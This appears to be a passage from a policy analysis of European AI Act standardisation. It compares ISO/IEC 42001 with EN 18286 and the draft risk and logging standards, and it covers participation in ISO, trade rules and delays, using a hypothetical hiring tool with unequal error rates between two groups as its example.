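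Whatever the size of that loss, Article 9 of the Act requires the company to identify and then estimate the foreseeable risks to applicants' fundamental rights, which here include the right not to suffer discrimination. A qualified person in group B is 2.25 times as likely to be wrongly rejected as one in group A. If both groups had group A's rate, 250 fewer qualified people would be wrongly rejected.

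The European Commission set out the order of measures in the webinar. The company must first eliminate or reduce the risk through design as far as technically feasible, for instance by correcting the training data. It then adds controls for the remaining risk where appropriate, such as human review of rejections, and gives the people who use the tool information and, where appropriate, training. Before putting the tool into service, the company must also test it against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the company defined in advance. If the company had allowed a difference of at most two percentage points between the groups, the tool would fail, because the actual difference is five.

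The two-point limit is also invented, and the Act contains no such figure. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) argues that technical standards cannot certify compliance with fundamental rights, because violations depend on context and require a court's judgement. If this is right, neither JTC 21 nor SC 42 could write a clause that decides whether a gap between 9% and 4% is lawful. A standard could still require the company to measure the gap, try to reduce it and record its reasons.

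A company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 also has to look beyond the €4,000. Clause 6.1.4 requires it to have a formal process for assessing how its AI systems may affect individuals, groups and society, to document the results, and to consider them in its risk assessment. A serious assessment of a hiring tool would cover the people who lose out, and would probably uncover the 450 rejections.

The clause requires the company to assess the effects on people, but not to reduce them to any particular level. It does not prescribe error rates by group or prioritise design changes over other measures. Disclosure is optional. *AI system impact assessment*, a summary of the clause by the compliance vendor Cyberday, says the company may share the findings with relevant parties where suitable. The company also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it could document the 9% rate, judge it tolerable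 and keep its certificate, although anti-discrimination law would still apply.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to consider people's interests, so the Commission's statement in January 2025 that ISO understands risk as "organisational risk" oversimplifies the standard. But the standard lets the company decide how much weight to give those interests against its own, and the Act removes part of that discretion.

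### Is the gap overstated?

Supporters of the international standards can point to more than one clause, because ISO and IEC published a full standard on impact assessment in 2025, too late for the JRC to consider in its brief. According to its abstract, ISO/IEC 42005 (ISO/IEC, 2025) gives guidance on how and when to assess effects on individuals and societies, and on how to connect the results to an organisation's risk management. *Why consider AI system impact assessments*, from the British technology trade association techUK, presents it together with ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 as a structured approach that ensures AI systems' outputs are safe.

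That claim is too strong, because an assessment can reveal a harm that no one then removes. ISO/IEC 42005 is also guidance and could not support a presumption of conformity by itself. But it is evidence against the criticism that ISO and IEC neglect people, and a European standard could use its method.

The ISO definition of risk is arguably flexible enough to nearly match the Act's if the hiring company makes fair treatment of applicants one of its objectives, because every wrongful rejection is then a deviation from that objective. This flexibility is not enough for the Act, which also has to bind companies that do not already want to treat applicants fairly.

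The gap looks smaller in cybersecurity. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, examined the existing standards in *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (2023). It started from the view that "what is applicable to software could be applicable to AI", as quoted in Digital Watch's *ENISA explores cybersecurity of AI and standardisation*, but called for further guidance. This agrees with the JRC's view that ordinary security controls remain useful and that the gap concerns attacks on data and models.

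The Estonian standards body, EVS, and the European Commission partly agree about ISO/IEC 42001. EVS's *AI management standard* recommends it as a framework that helps organisations meet their legal obligations but does not replace the law. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission acknowledges that the standard helps to set up an AI management system, but not the quality management system that the Act requires.

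The Commission was open to international standards, and told Corporate Europe Observatory that CEN and CENELEC could adopt suitable ones and submit them for assessment. In slides for Standards Norway's *Seminar AI and Standards* (2025), Evas called this principle "international first" and limited it to standards that share the Act's objectives and approach and cover the same types of risk. ISO/IEC 42001 fails that test as a substitute for the Act's rules, even with clause 6.1.4, because an organisation can meet the standard without reducing a serious risk to people. The case against the rest of SC 42's work is much less complete.

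### Who takes part in ISO?

Corporate Europe Observatory also asked the Commission whether JTC 21's reliance on ISO standards was a concern, given that small companies, academics and civil society have less representation in ISO. The question mentioned the JRC's findings on content too, and the Commission answered only that part. It credited European experts with helping to align some international standards with EU law, but did not address whose interests those experts represent.

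Gornet and Maxwell explain that the composition of ISO matters in Europe because its standards can become harmonised standards and acquire legal effects there. They note that industry is the largest stakeholder group in ISO, which brings technical knowledge but may also let companies steer the results. Their source for this dates from 2004, long before SC 42 existed, so it supports a general concern about ISO better than a claim about the AI committee.

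The available figures on participants' backgrounds cover JTC 21 but not SC 42. Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 JTC 21 participants and classed more than half as corporate participants or consultants, 16% as academics and 9% as civil society. The Commission replied that more than 200 experts were registered. It later told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts, according to a questionnaire launched within JTC 21 in March 2025. The two results are hard to compare because a self-employed consultant might count as a consultant in one and as an independent in the other.

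In the same reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission came closer to the original complaint by acknowledging that the European organisations it funds to represent small companies, consumers, workers and environmental interests still have difficulty contributing to international standards. It said the main obstacles were long and costly procedures, the governance of the standards bodies, and a lack of awareness and skills. On average, the EU gives the consumer organisation ANEC €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation ETUC €366,000 for all their standardisation work, of which AI is a small part.

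Unequal participation might be part of the reason SC 42 wrote standards around the needs of organisations, but neither the Commission nor its critics have shown this. Reviewing the finished text would not settle the complaint about participation, because a committee made up almost entirely of companies could write a standard that matches the Act while giving the people the Act protects little say in it.

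## What did Europe write instead, and which ISO/IEC standards still count?

By September 2024, JTC 21 had decided to write several of the most important standards itself. It declined to develop the standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO/IEC. The trustworthiness standard covers subjects such as logging, human oversight and accuracy. The stated reason was "the specificities of the European context", according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). JTC 21 also started its own quality management standard to answer the Commission's request and help put the Act into practice.

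ETUC did not explain which specificities mattered. The most likely explanation is the JRC's criticism of ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894, which the Commission had presented in May. A JTC 21 project list of 31 August 2024, which ETUC attached, supports this. In the entry for ISO/IEC 42001, the committee noted that the Commission would not harmonise the standard. It also recorded a Belgian vote against the adoption project and left open whether Europe still needed one.

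Elsewhere in the list, JTC 21 said it preferred international work wherever possible, to limit divergence and speed up delivery. It reserved European drafting for cases where that was necessary or more efficient.

### EN 18286, the quality management standard

The new project became EN 18286:2026, *Artificial intelligence – Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, and the formal vote closed on 11 June, according to iTeh Standards. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard a month later, nearly two years after the project began.

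In the enquiry draft, JTC 21 defined quality as the characteristics that fulfil regulatory requirements. It took the definition from ISO 9000, ISO's vocabulary for quality management, and added the word "regulatory". ISO 9001, the general ISO standard on quality management, also includes customers' expectations. Under EN 18286, a hiring tool that fully satisfies its buyer still lacks quality if it breaks the Act.

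JTC 21 still borrowed a good deal from ISO. About half of the draft's management terms come from the common ISO structure behind ISO/IEC 42001, and five machine learning terms, including "training" and "prediction", come from SC 42's ISO/IEC 22989. But the draft has no normative references. JTC 21 copied in the definitions it wanted, so a provider can apply the standard without buying an ISO text, and the rest of SC 42's vocabulary is not included.

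The two standards also differ in scope. A company that applies ISO/IEC 42001 builds its management system around its organisation. Under the draft EN 18286, a provider must first decide which AI systems its quality management system covers, then set the boundaries of that management system based on the law and each AI system's intended purpose. In BSI webinar slides titled *EN 18286*, Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) divide the standard into two layers. The management clauses are closest to ISO/IEC 42001, while the clauses on designing and operating AI systems are closest to EU product law and ISO 13485, the quality management standard for medical devices.

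The enquiry draft addressed any organisation that provides AI systems. In the later scope statement, JTC 21 added that the standard is primarily for providers of high-risk systems. Naderi and colleagues estimate that, for a provider without high-risk systems, an auditor could apply about 47% of the clauses as they stand and another 37% after some reinterpretation. The remaining 16% or so would have no content for such a provider, which would probably get more from ISO/IEC 42001.

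### What the citation covers

The October 2026 decision that cited EN 18286 concerns harmonised standards for high-risk AI systems, according to Digital Policy Alert. The standard targets Article 17. Following it does not show that a provider's AI system meets Articles 9 to 15, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says the standard "changes everything".

EN 18286 leaves those requirements to other documents. Under the enquiry draft, the provider must choose how to comply with each of them, using one or more of four options:

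- harmonised standards that the Commission has cited
- common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission adopts itself
- other standards
- other technical specifications or solutions, including ones the provider has developed.

Providers can use ISO/IEC standards under the third option. For example, a provider could use ISO/IEC 24029-2, which covers testing the robustness of neural networks with formal (mathematical) methods, as evidence that it complies with Article 15. It would have to persuade the authorities that the method was sufficient.

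### ISO/IEC 42001 compared with Article 17

JTC 21 included a table of correspondence with ISO/IEC 42001 in Annex D of EN 18286. The table below is instead organised by the elements of Article 17, with some related ones merged. Its assessments of ISO/IEC 42001 come from Naderi and colleagues, except for the risk management entry, which is based on the clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 itself.

| Article 17 element | In ISO/IEC 42001 | To add for EN 18286 |
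|---|---|---|
| Strategy for complying with the Act, including conformity assessment | Nothing | A documented strategy |
| Design, verification and validation | Requirements for processes, and controls that the company selects | Requirements and checks for each AI system |
| Data management | Controls that the company selects | Mandatory procedures |
| Risk management | Risk and impact assessments, judged by the company's own criteria | A link to the risk management that Article 9 requires |
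| Monitoring after sale | Evaluation of the organisation's performance | Monitoring of the AI systems themselves |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Nothing | A reporting procedure |
| Communication with authorities and notified bodies (official outside assessors) | Nothing | A communication procedure |
| Documents and records | Close match | Technical documentation and instructions for use |
| Resources | Close match | Little |
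| Responsibilities of managers and staff | Close match | Little |

If the company with the hiring tool already has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it can keep its AI policy, division of responsibilities, staff training, document control and internal audits, with some changes to their scope. It does not need a second management system, because JTC 21 designed EN 18286 to fit into existing ones. BSI's *What is this standard BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) advises certified companies to start from the mapping between the Act's obligations and their current system.

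Most of the new work concerns the tool itself. The company must write down how the tool will comply with the Act, set requirements for it, validate it against them and monitor it in use. It also needs a procedure for serious incidents, which the draft, following the Act, defines to include breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. If the company found after launch that the tool unlawfully discriminated against group B, it might have to report this to an authority, and its ISO/IEC 42001 system would not have prepared it to do so.

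Naderi and colleagues describe these additions as a layer of evidence about each system, not extra bureaucracy. That is easier to accept for a company with one high-risk system than for one with twenty. Shared policies and audits grow slowly as a company adds systems, but each system needs its own requirements, tests and monitoring. BSI gives no cost figures. It also sells training and certification for AI standards, so it has an interest in presenting the two standards as complementary.

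### The draft risk standard and ISO/IEC 23894

EN 18286 covers the organisational side of risk management, but JTC 21 is writing the detailed rules for Article 9 in a separate standard, prEN 18228 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). Europe has also adopted SC 42's guidance on AI risk, ISO/IEC 23894, so it will have two standards on the subject. Unlike that guidance, prEN 18228 is meant to contain requirements that protect people from a particular AI system.

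The EN 18286 enquiry draft reproduces several definitions from prEN 18228. JTC 21 defines harm as injury or damage to health, interference with fundamental rights, or damage to property or the environment. The Commission's phrase "injury or damage" left it unclear whether a discriminatory rejection counts as harm, but under JTC 21's definition it does. A provider judges the severity of a harm to fundamental rights by factors such as how many people it affects, whether it is reversible and whether it affects children.

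JTC 21 also listed ways to check whether measures against such harms work. A provider can consult the people affected or civil society groups, test the system in real conditions, ask independent experts to review it, or consult the public bodies that enforce fundamental rights. None of these is required, but they bring in people from outside the company.

JTC 21 refused a joint project, but its approach still draws on ISO/IEC work. The EN 18286 draft takes its definition of a hazard from ISO/IEC Guide 51, on safety, and its definition of risk control from ISO/IEC Guide 63, on medical devices. JTC 21 followed an older ISO tradition of making products safe rather than the ISO tradition of managing an organisation's risks.

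Applying product safety methods to fundamental rights has been difficult. In 2024 JTC 21 set up three groups to work on terminology, how the standard should fit with existing risk frameworks, and when a risk is acceptable. Acceptability is probably the hardest, because a company that follows ISO/IEC 23894 can set its own limit, while people writing a standard for the Act have to restrict that freedom without knowing the system in question. In December 2025 the drafters were still working through more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). They had already put aside a catalogue of risks to save time. Naderi and colleagues still listed the standard as a draft in July 2026.

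### SC 42 projects still in the programme

JTC 21 kept many joint projects with SC 42, mostly on technical subjects where a difference in the concept of risk matters less. ISO/IEC leads the drafting in most of these projects, and JTC 21 takes part.

| Subject | SC 42 document | Latest dated step | Likely role under the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | ISO/IEC 24970 | Enquiry closing on 10 February 2026 | Technical support for a European logging standard |
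| Transparency | ISO/IEC 12792 | International edition published in 2025 | Reference |
| Data quality | ISO/IEC 5259 series | Vote to adopt it unchanged, reported in September 2024 | Reference for a European dataset standard |
| Robustness of neural networks | ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Ballot open in December 2025 | Source of test methods |
| Accuracy of language systems | ISO/IEC 23282 | Committee draft, with comments due by 12 December 2025 | Source of evaluation methods |
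| Generative AI terms | Amendments to ISO/IEC 22989 and 23053 | Approved with comments by December 2025 | Terminology |

ISO/IEC 24970, the logging standard, has the best claim to a direct role. It describes the capabilities a logging system needs and a common model for the information it records, and also contains requirements. Because it is a joint project, JTC 21 could attach an Annex Z to the European edition. But JTC 21 is also writing its own logging standard. CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), the catalogue page for a July draft, links that text to the AI Act, M/593 and M/613. The European text therefore looks like the main candidate for citation on record keeping, with ISO/IEC 24970 supplying technical detail.

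ISO/IEC 12792 is a taxonomy of the kinds of information people may need about an AI system. It can help a provider organise its instructions for use, but it does not require anyone to disclose anything. JTC 21 planned to put disclosure requirements in its trustworthiness framework, in a part that in December 2025 still combined logging, transparency and human oversight.

JTC 21 voted to adopt the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data directly while drafting its own standard on datasets. The European standard is to set requirements for creating and managing datasets, with measures of qualities such as representativeness and completeness. In December 2025 the drafters were still asking for contributions and expected a working draft around the turn of the year. JTC 21 similarly has two projects on bias. One is ISO/IEC TS 12791, a joint technical specification with SC 42 on treating unwanted bias in some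 types of machine learning. The other is a European standard on managing bias under the Act.

The choice between joint and European drafting was not always based on principle. SC 42 leads the work on evaluating language systems, while JTC 21 itself is writing the equivalent standard for computer vision, although nothing in the Act suggests that computer vision has a greater need for a European standard.

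### Trade and duplicated work

The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade includes a code of good practice for standards bodies. Under the code, they must base their standards on existing international ones, or the relevant parts of them, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate, for instance because they give insufficient protection.

A critic of JTC 21 could argue that Europe should have built on ISO/IEC 42001, which had been available since December 2023. A company that sells AI worldwide may now need EN 18286 for the EU and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for customers elsewhere. This burdens a foreign company that invested early in the ISO standard more than a European one that waited.

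The first part of the defence is that, under the code, international standards should serve as a basis and need not be copied. JTC 21's project list describes the quality management standard as building on ISO/IEC 42001 and other ISO/IEC standards. The shared terms and the table of correspondence support this description, although the clauses on AI systems draw more on product law. The second part is that the exception for insufficient protection seems to apply, because an organisation can meet ISO/IEC 42001 while leaving a serious risk to people in place.

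That defence is strong for the quality management and risk standards. It is weaker for subjects such as computer vision, where JTC 21 would have to show why an international method of measuring accuracy would protect people less. EN 18286 is also voluntary, so it does not shut out providers that show compliance in other ways, but a company that relies on ISO/IEC 42001 must prove more to the authorities.

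The amount of duplication depends on how well the two standards fit together. Naderi and colleagues found high overlap in all six management areas they compared, from planning to performance evaluation. If auditors accept the same evidence for both, a global company mainly pays for the additional work on its high-risk systems, and the Act would require most of that work anyway. If auditors insist on separate audits, the trade argument becomes stronger.

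### Did separate drafting cause the delays?

Commission officials told JTC 21 in November 2025 that the delays were largely due to a shortage of technical expertise. Drafting separate European standards may still have contributed, because European and international projects compete for the same people. In August 2024, for example, Adam Leon Smith was listed as editor of the European quality management standard and of two joint projects, on logging and on unwanted bias.

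Progress since then does not show that European drafting is slower. The quality management and logging projects were both at an early stage in August 2024. Smith later reported in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the "home-grown" quality management standard had overtaken the logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, whose ballot was still a few weeks away. One pair of projects is weak evidence, but the joint work on language systems had also only reached the committee draft stage by December 2025.

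Where a finished international standard existed, writing a separate European one clearly took longer than adopting it. Europe took about six and a half months to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 once it started. If JTC 21 had started when the standard came out, it could have had a European edition by the summer of 2024, two years before EN 18286. But the Commission would not have cited that edition.

After a legal review of a working draft of the cybersecurity standard in 2025, the Commission asked for so many improvements that the drafters began a comprehensive rewrite. The Commission also committed to assessing every standard in the request before it goes to enquiry. This may save time later, but it adds a step before the public can comment.

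CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to shorten the procedure, and JTC 21 then set strict time limits for resolving comments. EN 18286 still went through a formal vote, which closed almost five months after its enquiry ended.

Because standards were missing, the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. The legislators instead adopted a postponement in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems would have applied. The Commission had not yet cited EN 18286 by then. Under the new timetable, providers of those systems have more than thirteen months between the standard's citation and the start of their duties.
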